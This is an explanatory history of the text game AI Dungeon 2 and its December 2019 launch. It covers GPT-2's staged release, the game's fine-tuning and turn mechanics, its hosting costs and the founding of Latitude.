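# The launch of AI Dungeon 2 in December 2019

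## What was AI Dungeon 2, and which model did it depend on?

AI Dungeon 2 was a free text adventure, a computer game played through written descriptions and typed commands. A language model, a program that predicts the next words in a text, wrote the reply to anything the player entered. Nick Walton, a computer science student at Brigham Young University (BYU) in Utah, released the game on 5 December 2019. He built it on the largest version of GPT-2, a language model that the AI company OpenAI had published in full one month earlier. So many people played that download charges forced the game offline within days.

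Text adventures date from the 1970s. In a classic one such as Zork, a designer writes every room, object and outcome in advance, and a component called a parser compares the player's commands with the verbs and nouns the designer thought of, so "open the window" may work where "smash the window" fails. PC Gamer's *This AI writes a text adventure while you play it* contrasted this with AI Dungeon 2, where players wrote plain English and got a response to nearly anything. According to the launch post on the game's own blog, AI Dungeon 2 (2019), anything a player could express in language could be an action.

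Players began a session by choosing a setting; the blog Sample Reality lists fantasy, mystery and apocalyptic among the genres. The game then displayed an opening paragraph addressed to "you", followed by a bare prompt. In a session pasted into the comments under the launch post, the player was Falco, a spy in Chicago with a concealed pistol and a syringe of poison, eavesdropping on Russian diplomats who planned to take the city by force. When the player typed an instruction to change into a disguise, the game replied that Falco dressed as a street urchin, went to the nearest police station and asked for a policeman. The player then had Falco ask the policeman whether he was a robot, and the game's reply included the words "Yes I am" and, a few lines later, a denial. The help text included advice to start with a verb and put speech in quotation marks, and it described a "revert" command that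 undid the last action.

Walton started college in mechanical engineering and switched to computer science. He interned at self-driving car companies and did research in BYU's Perception, Control, and Cognition Laboratory, which works on deep learning, the training of large networks of simple numerical units on data. He told Harris (2020), in *Creating the ever-improvising text adventures of AI Dungeon 2*, that he worked there with Professor David Wingate, who advised him on the game. The lab also sponsored the game.

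### GPT-2 and next-word prediction

Aaron Reed's *2019*, part of 50 Years of Text Games, explains how a language model works using the unfinished question "Would you prefer chicken or". A model that has processed enough English gives "beef" or "fish" a high probability as the next word, and gives a word that isn't a food a low one.

The model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, called the context, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A few dozen repetitions produce a paragraph. The model's predictions depend only on its training and the context. Unlike the software of an ordinary game, it keeps no separate record of who is in the room, what the hero is carrying or which characters are dead.

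Training sets the model's parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that determine its predictions. The training software runs the model over real text, compares each prediction with the word that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more probable. The largest version of GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the training text was 40 gigabytes from 8 million web pages, which OpenAI had gathered by following links that Reddit users had posted and other users had voted up. Nobody had to label the text, because the correct answer for each prediction was the next word in it.

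This procedure was not specific to stories or games, but GPT-2 picked up the style and subject of whatever text it had to continue. OpenAI found that it could stay coherent for a page or more, though it usually took a few tries to get a good sample. On subjects that were common in the training text, about half the samples were reasonable. One of OpenAI's examples was *The Lord of the Rings*, which was promising for a fantasy game. Walton told Harris that a model learning to predict the next word also learns to predict the next event, such as that somebody who gets stabbed might die.

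OpenAI listed repetitive text, abrupt changes of topic and descriptions of fires burning under water among GPT-2's failures. The model also often made mistakes about whom or what a pronoun referred to, which would produce some odd scenes in a story. It scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests this skill. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score above 92%.

### The staged release

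OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but declined to publish the full model, fearing that people would use it to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It released a much smaller version instead, calling the decision an experiment and saying it was not sure the decision was right. OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but it expected that withholding the model would limit how many groups could do so at first and allow more time for discussion.

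The experiment became a staged release, starting with the smallest model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the process, gives each model's size and release month. ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) gives the exact day of the last stage.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
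|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector of GPT-2 text |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report by Solaiman and colleagues |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Updated report and a stronger detector |

Articles from the time often list the two smallest models with 117 million and 345 million parameters. These are the same models; OpenAI's *gpt-2*, the page that accompanies the code, attributes the older figures to a counting error.

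By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but none had released a model of the largest size. Later that month, two master's students at Brown University released one. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how the pair, who had no earlier experience with language models, adapted the code of a similar model called Grover and rebuilt the training text by collecting links from Reddit. They put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. On most test sets, their model came close to OpenAI's in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text.

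They defended publishing by arguing that if two students could do this, many other people could too, so OpenAI's delay protected little. They also argued that large language models were the best available tool for recognising machine-written text, so defenders needed them. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had meant to publish a replica of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking with researchers.

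When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it wanted to help people detect GPT-2's output and to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. It also reported what it and its partners had learned in nine months. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of news text from three of the models. The largest scored 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter model 6.07. OpenAI treated the small gap between the top two as a reason to release the largest, because the 774-million-parameter model had been public since August and the full model would fool people only slightly more. Solaiman and colleagues add that the largest model improved mainly in its best outputs and less on average.

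The Middlebury Institute of International Studies had fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on a smaller set of texts) to produce propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. OpenAI's new detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's text. Three months earlier, OpenAI had written that a detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy in real use. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human writing would mislabel 50,000 of every million human-written posts.

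OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. On the public forums it monitored, some people discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but they showed little technical understanding and none had posted code for it. Solaiman and colleagues admit that this kind of monitoring would miss a government or a capable criminal group. The case for release therefore rested less on proof that the model was harmless than on how little it added to what was already available and the ability of determined people to build their own. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that the staged release of GPT-2 set off a debate and that some researchers still recommend the tactic.

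Solaiman and colleagues also wrote that GPT-2, unlike Microsoft's chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, could not learn bad habits from its users. But users could still steer it with malicious prompts, and future products would need to be designed with this in mind. AI Dungeon 2, released to the public a month later, accepted any prompt.

### The first AI Dungeon

Walton had already made one game with GPT-2. In early 2019 he began playing Dungeons & Dragons with his brothers. In this tabletop game, one player, the dungeon master, describes the world and decides the results of the other players' actions, and they can attempt anything they think of. That March, at a hackathon, a short event where programmers build projects, Walton tried to make GPT-2 the dungeon master. 50 Years of Text Games mistakenly dates GPT-2's first release to April, just before the hackathon, but the small model had been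 public since February.

The first AI Dungeon ran on this smallest model, as Boing Boing's *AI Dungeon offers infinite, baffling adventures created with GPT-2* describes. Walton wrote the first couple of sentences and the verbs that began each possible action, and the model wrote the rest. At every turn, the program gave the model the opening, the latest block of story and the player's chosen action, and the model returned a new block and a new menu of actions. The context left out everything that had happened between the opening and the latest block, so the story could hardly build on it.

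Players chose actions from the menu and could not type their own. A transcript in 50 Years of Text Games shows four options at each step, including "You attack me with a slice of bread; you don't get a chance." AI Weirdness' *Dungeon crawling or lucid dreaming* (2019) counts three options and calls them very strange. The text scrolled slowly to hide the wait while the server produced the next part.

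Reed dates this version to 15 April 2019, while Walton told Harris that he released it in May. Both put its audience at a few thousand people at most. Solaiman and colleagues list gaming in their table of beneficial uses of GPT-2 and cite AI Dungeon for it. They write that the variety of such early uses gave them confidence that larger models would bring further benefits. Walton's first game was therefore a very small part of the argument for releasing the model that his second game needed.

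After that model was released, Walton put it into his game, fine-tuned it on interactive stories and replaced the menu with a text field. The new model had about twelve times as many parameters as the old one, and according to Reed, the improvement astonished Walton. The earlier game had mostly produced gibberish, but now the output felt for the first time like stories, though wacky ones.

Before November, Nathan Whitmore, a graduate student at Northwestern University, had already made a similar game that accepted typed actions. It received an enthusiastic write-up on AI Weirdness in September, and according to Futurism's *Get Ye Flask*, it used a substantially weaker version of GPT-2. A small model will continue any sentence a player types, but the larger one was more likely to produce a continuation that followed from the sentence. A free text field is not much use without relevant continuations.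 It is hard to judge how much of the improvement required the full 1.5 billion parameters, since Walton went straight from the smallest model to the largest. The Cornell ratings suggest that the August model might have been nearly as good, though they measured news articles, not adventures.

mxdwn's *AI Dungeon 2 is an “Infinite” Text-Based Adventure Game* quotes Walton's post on the lab's blog, in which he named computational cost as the restriction on the first game. A bigger model costs more to run, and replies to whatever players type can't be prepared in advance. Walton got around this by using Google Colab, a service that runs code from a browser on Google's machines and is free in its basic form. When a commenter on the AI Dungeon 2 blog urged him to put the game on its own server, he answered that he would love to, but computing was expensive and Colab was free.

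## How did the game turn a player's sentence into the next part of a story?

The GPT-2 model that OpenAI published would continue a player's sentence in any style that fit, such as a forum post or a news article. Walton needed it to answer every command with a short piece of story addressed to "you", so he fine-tuned it on existing interactive stories and wrote an ordinary program to prepare each input and clean up each output. *How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code* (Hua and Raley, 2023) divides the code of GPT-2 applications generally in the same way. Core code defines the model and makes the predictions, while ancillary code turns the predictions into something usable, such as a recipe or an adventure game.

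### Fine-tuning on interactive stories

The stories came from chooseyourstory.com, a website where amateur writers publish branching stories, in which readers pick an action at each step and then read what happens. Walton named the site in a lab post that mxdwn Games quotes. During launch week, he told other programmers in an online discussion that he had scraped the site, using a script to copy its pages automatically, and had selected stories in the second person. He had found almost no other source with a format consistent enough to make this easy.

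The guide that accompanies the game's code, AIDungeon, describes how he prepared the text. He first stored each story as a tree, with the opening at the root and an action and its result at every branch. He then converted the trees into one large text file, in which each story began with a start marker and an opening paragraph. Next came a line with a ">" sign and an action, a paragraph with the result, another action, and so on up to an end marker. By learning to predict this file, the model learned to follow every ">" line with a paragraph of consequences. During the game, the player supplied the ">" line.

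Walton also gave his training settings. The file was about 30 megabytes, which he put from memory at around 8 million tokens. That is less than a thousandth of GPT-2's original training text, so nearly all of the model's general knowledge must have come from OpenAI's training. The learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters, was 0.0001. The batch size, the number of text samples processed before each adjustment, was 32. Walton ran about 1,000 adjustments, or steps, but preferred the model from step 550, which he recalled was about two full passes through the data.

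The figures are consistent. GPT-2 can read at most 1,024 tokens at a time, which gives:

550 steps × 32 samples × 1,024 tokens ≈ 18 million tokens

Dividing by 8 million gives 2.25 passes, or somewhat fewer if some samples were shorter than the maximum. The full 1,000 steps would have made about four passes.

Walton said that with batches smaller than 32, the model had tended to memorise parts of the text or favour whatever it had seen most recently. To train with batches of 32, he used eight Nvidia V100 processors with 32 gigabytes of memory each, available through his professor's lab. AIDungeon recommends a batch of about 8 for anyone with the 16-gigabyte version. When a programmer asked how he knew that the largest GPT-2 was better than the next size down, Walton said the smaller one might be equally effective and that he hadn't tried it enough to know.

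The training text for AI Dungeon 2 probably did not include Dungeons & Dragons rulebooks and adventures, although at least one later summary of the game lists them. In 2019, Walton named only chooseyourstory.com as a source. Aurora's hostile 2021 analysis of the training file, *AuroraPurgatio*, traces the file to a script in the game's own code and counts 93 hand-picked choose-your-own-adventure stories. A rulebook would also have fitted the format badly, because it has no sequence of actions and results.

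### One turn, step by step

A player who posts as montanaflynn typed "go to temple" in a session that crashed, and the session's error log includes a few lines of the game's code. The log and Walton's explanations are enough to reconstruct most of a turn.

Walton told Harris that the program first put the command into the second person. This usually meant adding "You" at the front, as in "You go to temple". The program applied the rule mechanically, so one player who typed "oh no" got back "You Oh no!".

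The program then joined the story so far to the player's new action and passed both to the model as a single piece of text, according to a line of code in montanaflynn's log. Walton said the story so far consisted of a sentence about the character and setting, which was included every time, and the most recent exchanges, each made up of one action and its result. This gave the new game a much longer memory than the first AI Dungeon.

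The number of exchanges that went in is less clear. The line of code in the log contains no number. In his description of the game, Walton recommends eight, and in the launch-week discussion he mentioned eight to ten. *Here Be Dragons*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives ten and attributes the figure to an interview with him. In *50 Years of Text Games*, Reed places the eight-exchange memory among the later improvements by Latitude, the company Walton founded after the launch to run the game. But players were already quoting Walton's figure of eight in launch week, so Reed's date is too late, and eight is the best-supported number for the release.

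The model then wrote its reply, apparently up to a fixed length. When the game got stuck in one player's session, one reply was "You feel strong" twelve times and another was "You enter the base" ten times. If each word, full stop and line break counts as a token, both replies are about 60 tokens long. Eight exchanges of that size, including the player's commands, would make a context of somewhat over 500 tokens, about half of GPT-2's limit.

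At this stage montanaflynn's graphics processor ran out of memory. To avoid repeating work, the program stored intermediate results for every token it had read or written, and this store grew with the text. The dimensions in the log show that the text had reached 581 tokens. At that length the store held about 89 million numbers, or 357 megabytes, and the program built a new, slightly larger one for each further token. Keeping more of the story in the context would have made such crashes more common.

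If the model finished generating a reply, the program cut off any incomplete sentence at the end, because a model that stops after a fixed number of tokens often stops mid-sentence. The program also removed end markers, though fragments of them still appeared on some players' screens.

The program also seems to have searched each reply for phrases that signalled an ending. Two players whose characters lived "happily ever after" saw a message congratulating them on winning. Another player's character, a peasant named Jubal, was arguing with a woman in his field when a line of dialogue included the words "before you die", and the game announced that the player had died. If the program found no such phrase, it displayed the reply, stored the exchange and waited for the next command.

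### Repetition and the "revert" command

Walton told Harris that repetition was a big problem with GPT-2, especially at low temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. If the model gives one token a probability of 80% and the only alternative 20%, the program picks them in those proportions at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the odds become 94% to 6%. A low temperature keeps a story sensible, but it makes the program choose the most likely token nearly every time. After a phrase has appeared twice, the most likely continuation is often the same phrase again. *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (2019) compared the smallest GPT-2 with an earlier story-writing model. GPT-2 made stronger use of the context, but it was just as repetitive when the program favoured the most likely words.

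Walton's remedy was to penalize words that the model had already used. According to *Here Be Dragons*, he took the idea from *CTRL* (2019), which presents a language model, about the size of GPT-2, that users can steer with special codes. Such a penalty has to be mild because any story needs to repeat "you", "the" and its characters' names.

The program also tried to detect loops. When it found one, it displayed the message "Woops that action caused the model to start looping" and asked for a different action. It still missed many loops. One player commented under the launch post on the AI Dungeon blog that the game began repeating itself after 15 to 20 commands, and another said they usually hit a loop or a crash after six or seven.

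The "You feel strong" session comes from the same comments. The player's character had just taken a cure during a zombie outbreak, and the game described him as feeling healthy, strong and free. It soon answered commands such as "go home to mom" and "resurrect kevin" with only "You feel strong". Each reply became part of the context, which made the same sentence even more likely on the next turn. The warning appeared only when the player typed "feel strong".

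Players could use the "revert" command to escape a loop, because it removed an exchange from the context. But they had to use it early, since after several turns of looping, undoing one left the others in the text. The command also didn't help when the game froze, and one commenter asked for a way to revert in that situation instead of losing the whole story.

### A story with no record of its world

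Another player's session from launch week shows how the game handled facts. The player's character was Thomas, a wizard with a staff and a spellbook who had just arrived at a ruin. When the player typed "eat a rock", the game had Thomas chew it, dislike the taste and spit it out after half a minute. A few turns later Thomas had run home, and the player told him to stab his mother. He stabbed her with a dagger, then killed his father. The player typed "devour his soul", and the game had Thomas eat a tree, in almost the same words it had used for the rock. Two commands later the player typed "ascend to godhood", and the game replied that Thomas had done so and that the world was now his.

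That last reply shows why players could claim almost anything. The program had put the command into the story as a statement about what "you" did, and no rule checked whether a wizard could become a god. The model only had to continue the text plausibly, and in an interactive story the paragraph after an action usually describes it happening. One player noticed that a command to look for books on restoration magic could fail, while a command to gather knowledge of it moved the story forward because it assumed the knowledge was there. *Here Be Dragons* describes *The Squire*, a short film whose script came from a session of the game. In the film, roadside bandits hand over their sword because the hero asks for it.

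The dagger shows how the game lost facts. A conventional adventure could have blocked Thomas from stabbing anyone unless he had a blade. In AI Dungeon 2, the staff and spellbook were just words in the context, and "stab" made "dagger" a likely word to come next. By Walton's account, the text given to the model should still have included the character's description, so a longer memory might not have helped.

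In longer sessions, the limit also meant that the model lost anything older than the last eight or so exchanges, unless the sentence about the character and setting included it. Names could also get mixed up because, according to AI Dungeon's help page for later versions, the model is more likely to use a name again once it has appeared in the text, sometimes for a different character. In the peasant's session, the woman in the field introduced herself as Nalia and soon afterwards said, "I'm Nalia, my name is Jubal".

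The tree passage is a loop that runs over several turns, and it is also evidence in the dispute about the game's memory. Thomas had eaten the rock six exchanges earlier. The model might have memorised the wording from a training story, but more likely the earlier passage was still in its context. If so, the game's memory already covered at least six exchanges at launch, which fits Walton's account better than Reed's.

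Reed points out that adding an inventory to a conventional text adventure is fairly easy, but teaching one to a game based on GPT was almost impossible. Latitude's later remedies mostly worked by improving the context. Players could pin facts to be included in it on every turn, and AI Dungeon's *What is the Memory System?* describes another feature that automatically summarises the story. In Latitude's newer game Voyage, which it opened to everyone in August 2026, software instead keeps a record of inventory, health and relationships alongside the text that the model writes. A program can check this record to see whether a character owns a dagger.

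### The dispute over the training stories

Fine-tuning had a more lasting effect than anything in the context because it changed the model's weights, which were the same in every session. Reed reports that writers on chooseyourstory.com later noticed their characters' names appearing suspiciously often in the game.

Their objections had started in the week of the launch. On an interactive fiction forum, one member of the site complained that Walton had taken "tons of stories" without warning a small community, and worried that the publicity would bring a crowd of newcomers. Another participant pointed out that the site's copyright terms forbade reproducing large portions of its content without written permission. This person was unsure whether feeding stories to an algorithm counted as reproducing them if the output was not a copy, but thought that asking first would have avoided much of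 the trouble.

Walton had also published the training file on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Anyone could read the stories there, and Reed says this is what upset some of the writers. Publishing the file was a simpler matter than training on it, because the file was plainly a copy of their work.

On 7 December, Walton confirmed on Twitter that the file was the training data and said he should probably move it elsewhere. He deleted it from GitHub the next day, according to Aurora, who identifies the entry in the project's change history. Aurora was attacking Latitude over a later dispute about content filtering, but others can easily check the dated entry. The file could still be recovered from the history, and the script that had collected the stories stayed public.

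Walton also apologised to the site's members and joined their chat server. A participant in the forum discussion wrote that "everything is good now" and that one member had backed off from demanding large payments.

Deleting the file did not change the model, which had already trained on it. In May 2021, Aurora typed names from the stories into the game, including Count Grey, Doctor Kovas and the svelk, a race of dark elves. In the game's replies, they had the same kinds of roles as in the original stories.

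## Why did a free game run up tens of thousands of dollars in charges within days?

Each time someone started AI Dungeon 2, a machine at Google downloaded the whole fine-tuned model, about 5 gigabytes, from online storage that Walton's lab at BYU was paying for. Google charged the lab 30 to 40 cents for each download. The bill grew as the game became more popular, and because the game was free, it brought in no income to cover the charges.

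### The first three days

Walton was rushing to finish his last classes when he put the game online on 5 December 2019. According to Reed's 50 Years of Text Games, Walton wanted to see whether the improved version would attract new interest. It soon reached the top of Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers. Well-known gamers posted videos of themselves playing, and players shared many screenshots of their stories on Twitter. On 6 December, fans opened a discussion board for the game on Reddit.

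The first interruption was minor. A player reported an error in the comments on the AI Dungeon 2 blog. Walton replied that he had reached the download limit for the Colab file, and he posted a new link.

Late in the morning of 7 December, Utah time, Walton wrote on Twitter that the game was costing $10,000 a day. The date and time come from the ID number in a link to his post in *AI Dungeon 2*, a discussion on the forum Tildes. One participant there compared the figure with Wikipedia's hosting costs, which they put at $6,417 a day, and concluded that AI must need an enormous amount of computing. Another, Deimos, had read Walton's replies and pointed out that the money was going on data transfer.

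Walton took the game offline at about this time by withdrawing the model file, since he had no game server to switch off. A player's copy of the AIDungeon code page still has his notice that the model was "temporarily unavailable to download due to cost". People could still open the game in Colab and run its code, but several commenters on the launch post reported that it stopped with an error about a missing model file.

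Most of the figures for the game's audience come from Walton. He told Publishers Weekly (2020) that 100,000 people had played in the first week, and Reed quotes him giving the same number. The Daily Beast's *Meet the Mormon College Student Behind Viral Artificial Intelligence Game AI Dungeon*, published on 9 December, reports nearly 100,000 visitors in three days, though some may never have started a game. According to Reed, more than a million people had played by February 2020.

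*A Wizard, a Gamer, and a Robot Walk Into A Tavern*, a TechBuzz News article from later in 2020 that quotes Walton and his brother Alan, reports faster growth, with a million downloads in about a month. But one person could download the game many times, and none of these figures is an independent count.

### What each session cost

A player who opened the game in Colab got temporary use of a Google machine with a graphics processor. An installation script then downloaded the game's code and the model. One commenter who tried the script on a Chromebook got an error because the laptop lacked gsutil, Google's program for copying files to and from its cloud storage. The model therefore came from an ordinary Google storage account, and Google billed the account holder an egress charge, a fee for data going out. The person downloading pays nothing and usually sees no price.

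Colab deletes the files on a temporary machine after the session ends, so a player who came back the next day needed another copy. The 5-gigabyte file contained the trained model, though Reed describes it as training data.

Walton's figure of 30 to 40 cents a copy makes it possible to convert the charges into numbers of copies:

| Charge | Copies at 40 cents | Copies at 30 cents |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 (one day, according to Walton's tweet) | 25,000 | 33,000 |
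| $20,000 | 50,000 | 67,000 |
| $50,000 | 125,000 | 167,000 |

At $10,000 a day, a new session was starting about every three seconds.

The price per copy was surprisingly high. In *How to avoid AI Dungeon-style bills?*, another developer, sillysaurusx, asked how to share a GPT-2 model of the same size, which their team had trained on records of chess games. Each download of the 5.6-gigabyte file from Google's storage would cost 5.6 cents, sillysaurusx calculated, while Walton was paying five to seven times as much.

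Walton wrote that his costs came mainly from sending the model from storage in the United States to Colab machines that were "apparently running in Asia and Europe". Cloud companies generally charge more to move data between continents than within one. He suggested keeping a copy of the model in each part of the world and having the program detect where its Colab machine was and download the nearest copy.

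The gap between the two prices fits this explanation. But sillysaurusx was estimating a future bill and was unsure of having understood Google's pricing, and Walton's "apparently" suggests that he had inferred where the machines were. If he was right, the location of the storage accounted for most of the bill. The $50,000 corresponds to 125,000 to 167,000 copies, which would have cost about $7,000 to $9,300 at 5.6 cents each.

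Even the lower price would have been a problem for a free game with a large audience. The chess developer hoped to reach about 500,000 people for no more than a few hundred dollars, but the downloads would have cost $28,000 at 5.6 cents each.

A smaller file would also have lowered the charges. At four bytes per parameter, the model's 1.5 billion parameters take up 6 billion bytes, or 5.6 gigabytes as computers often count them. One programmer who replied to sillysaurusx asked about quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely in fewer bytes. Using two bytes instead of four would have halved the egress charge, though it might have made the model's output somewhat worse.

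### Two totals for the bill

Walton has given two different totals for the charges. In January 2020, he told Harris that the downloads had cost "over $20,000" within a few days. In a later account that Reed quotes, he put the total at $50,000 in three days.

According to the later account, the lab was willing to cover $2,000 a day and was still fine with $7,000. People became nervous at $15,000 and agreed at $20,000 that they had to do something. At $30,000 the lab prepared to shut the game down. Walton calls the $2,000 a daily bill, but he doesn't make clear whether the other amounts are daily bills or running totals. The five amounts can't all be bills for separate days, because they add up to $74,000.

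Few people would describe $50,000 as "over $20,000", though it is technically accurate. Some charges may have reached the lab after the interview, or Walton may have been using an early estimate. Neither account supports one explanation over the other.

The number of visitors doesn't settle the matter either. If each of the 100,000 visitors The Daily Beast reported had started the game once, the charge would have been $30,000 to $40,000. A $20,000 bill would mean that half to two thirds of them started it, which is plausible because the game kept crashing and then went offline. But people also liked the game enough to play again, so a $50,000 bill, or an average of 1.25 to 1.67 sessions per visitor, is equally plausible.

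The BYU lab, which had also supplied the processors for fine-tuning, paid these bills. The game itself ran on Google's machines and downloaded its model from Google's storage. Reed writes that Walton was desperate not to bankrupt his department or his adviser. Neither Reed's article nor the interview with Harris mentions a refund from Google.

### The peer-to-peer download

Volunteers had a replacement download working within about 12 hours of the shutdown. They shared the model as a torrent, a file that users download in pieces from one another's computers. familiarcycle's *How to run AI Dungeon 2 on your Windows box* (2019), dated 9 December, describes the game as running again, so the interruption lasted about two days at most.

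The game could stay on Colab because Google still supplied the computing for free, and only the model downloads had cost money. With the torrent, each Colab machine downloaded the model from other people's computers, so the lab's storage account no longer sent out 5 gigabytes for every session.

The drawback was that getting the torrent onto a Colab machine took "forever", according to familiarcycle. The chess developer had also considered a torrent, but thought people would get bored and leave if it took more than a couple of minutes. Downloading 5.6 gigabytes in two minutes requires about 370 megabits per second, and a torrent can reach that speed only if enough other users are uploading. The download command in familiarcycle's guide stopped sharing as soon as the file was complete, so players who used it uploaded only while they were downloading.

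Some players avoided the wait by downloading the model once and keeping it on their own computers. But few people had suitable hardware. AIDungeon recommended an Nvidia graphics card with at least 12 gigabytes of memory and warned that without one each turn could take a couple of minutes or more. A GTX 970 ran out of memory for familiarcycle, who ran the game on the computer's main processor instead and put up with the delay. Alan Walton told TechBuzz News that the first version needed at least a GTX 1080 Ti, which fewer than 1% of desktop users owned, and that no phone or games console could run it.

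### Apps and rented processors

The Daily Beast had expected the game to return that week as a subscription app, but the iPhone and Android apps arrived on 17 December and were free to play. Developer Braydon Batungbacal built them in a week, Walton told Harris, while Alan Walton helped build the system that hosted the model for large numbers of players.

Unlike the Colab version, the apps kept the model on a server, and the phone sent the player's command over the internet and displayed the reply. This almost eliminated the egress charge. A reply of 60 tokens is roughly 300 characters of text, so one copy of the model contained as much data as about 17 million replies.

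However, Walton's team now had to pay for the computing that Google had been giving away. It rented graphics processors powerful enough to run the model and paid for them whenever they were switched on, even if nobody was playing. If it rented too few, players had to wait or got errors. The bill had previously grown with the number of sessions, but now it depended on how many people were playing at once and how many turns they took.

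The system had problems at first. In the Tildes discussion *AI Dungeon 2*, one person could enter only a couple of commands before the app showed an error. Another participant wondered whether the model was running on the phone, and someone replied that this would mean waiting an hour between prompts.

To run the model on its servers, the team used Cortex, an open-source tool for putting machine-learning models online, which at the time worked only on Amazon's cloud. By the end of December, people could also play in a web browser without setting up Colab. Robertson's *The infinite text adventure AI Dungeon 2 is now easy to play online*, published in The Verge on 30 December, described the browser version as faster and more stable than the original.

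Hosting remained expensive. CoreWeave's *KFServing Working Group* (2020), a slide presentation by a company that rents out graphics processors, reports that AI Dungeon ran into budget, performance and capacity problems on Amazon's and Google's clouds. By then the game had more than 1.6 million registered users. CoreWeave dates the request for a new hosting system to January 2020, weeks after the apps came out. It moved the game from Cortex to its own system, which added or removed machines as traffic changed. The new system used Nvidia V100 processors, the type Walton had used for fine-tuning.

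According to the slides, the move halved the time players waited for a reply. CoreWeave's promotional page *AI Dungeon* reports a 76% reduction in computing costs. It attributes the saving partly to starting extra machines within 45 seconds, so fewer had to sit idle in case more players arrived. These are a supplier's figures about its own product, but Walton also complains on the page of months spent trying to keep up with demand at "mega-cloud prices".

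### Latitude and the open code

Walton asked players for money through Patreon, where supporters make monthly payments to people whose work they like. The campaign's stated purpose was to let him work on the game full time and add features such as voice support. By 30 December it was raising about $15,000 a month, according to Robertson. At the rate Walton had reported on 7 December, $15,000 would have covered a day and a half of downloads.

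Walton had expected to release a fun side project and take a job after graduating, he told TechBuzz News. Instead, he and Alan founded Latitude to run the game as a business. In January 2020, he told Harris there was "really no way to make a great experience" without a business's finances behind it. He planned to keep the basic game free and sell a premium version to pay for the servers. Latitude raised $750,000 and hired its first employees before the pandemic, according to Publishers Weekly. By August, it was charging $10 a month for a version that used GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2.

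Reed writes that Walton had considered a commercial game as early as the spring and was seriously thinking about it before the December release. The bill made him speed up his plans.

Latitude also stopped developing the game in the open. In December, AIDungeon had described the game as an open-source project and invited anyone to contribute, but the apps and the browser version ran on Latitude's private code. Latitude could not take back the original code and model, which were already on many other people's computers. Programmers made more than 400 copies of the code on GitHub in 2020, and two of these became popular unofficial versions with their own features. Someone also released a similar app, *The Infinite Story*, which made money from advertisements and led players to argue about what the open code entitled others to do.

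The 2019 model is still available. *AI Dungeon 2 GGUF*, by lukasstraub2, offers it in a file format for running language models on a home computer and recommends a low temperature of 0.4.

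## What did players and the press think it showed about language models?

Most journalists who covered AI Dungeon 2 in its first weeks reviewed it as a funny, unreliable game. Fewer people drew conclusions about language models from it, and many of those who did were programmers or academics. Some valued it as a test of GPT-2 that anyone could run, while others thought it showed how easily fluent text impresses people.

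### Reviews of a funny game

The day after the launch, James Vincent wrote in The Verge's *This AI text adventure game has pretty much infinite possibilities* (2019) that the game was very silly and a lot of fun. He also noticed that it did not keep its characters consistent and that it responded to each line without following a longer story. In his view, the player had to keep things going, as in an improv session, and would enjoy the game more by going along with its replies than by fighting them.

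PC Gamer's reviewer ranked AI Dungeon 2 among the most interesting uses of AI he had seen. His wizard discovered that he was responsible for the ruin he was exploring and then confronted his younger self. The reviewer compared the experience to chatting with an artificial therapist that was really running a surrealist game of Dungeons & Dragons. The Daily Beast's reporter also enjoyed how readily the stories turned grim, hilarious or surreal.

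A writer for Kotaku playing AI Dungeon 2 resurrected a skeleton who could not make a sound and asked her to sing in a band. She produced an ancient melody, and a delighted crowd appeared. Later the game dropped the skeleton from the story, and the writer kept playing without her.

By 30 December, Robertson was calling the game one of the coolest video game experiments of the year and comparing play to writing a novel with an easily distracted toddler who knew every cultural reference and cliché. In a custom Star Wars setting, words such as "Jedi" and "Palpatine" prompted almost accurate references to the films. Harris was less enthusiastic in January, ranking the game below both classic and modern text adventures, though its replies sometimes surprised him.

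These reviewers had all seen the game lose track of its story, but most of them didn't mind, because in a comedy a mistake like forgetting a skeleton can be funny. So their enthusiasm is weak evidence of how well GPT-2 would have done at a task where mistakes matter.

Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness about the odd output of neural networks, was better placed to compare because she had already played Whitmore's game, GPT-2 Adventure, and called it "incoherent and dreamlike". Using Data's *Eat the moon* reproduces part of her first AI Dungeon 2 session, in which she turned into a dragon and typed "Eat the moon". The game's response had her fly to the moon, eat it and feel very full. Shane listed the larger model, the penalty for repetition and the new training stories as improvements, but she thought the best part was the option to write a custom opening.

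### What people concluded about AI

The design company Big Medium concluded that GPT-2 was far ahead of earlier language models because it wrote whole coherent paragraphs, while they had only strung plausible words together. A programmer in the launch-week discussion agreed, writing that older methods had stayed coherent for only a few words, while most of the game's stories broke down only over several paragraphs. The programmer also thought people had badly overhyped GPT-2 as a source of fake news, since a propagandist needs only one article to reach many readers and a person can write it.

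Another participant called the game entertaining but a poor story generator, saying that it constantly contradicted the world it had set up. They gave the hypothetical example of a story in which a witch turns a king's three daughters into geese, and the next passage says that the daughters, "like all pink hippos", enjoy beer and cheese. They thought that the game's consistent stories were either vague or lucky.

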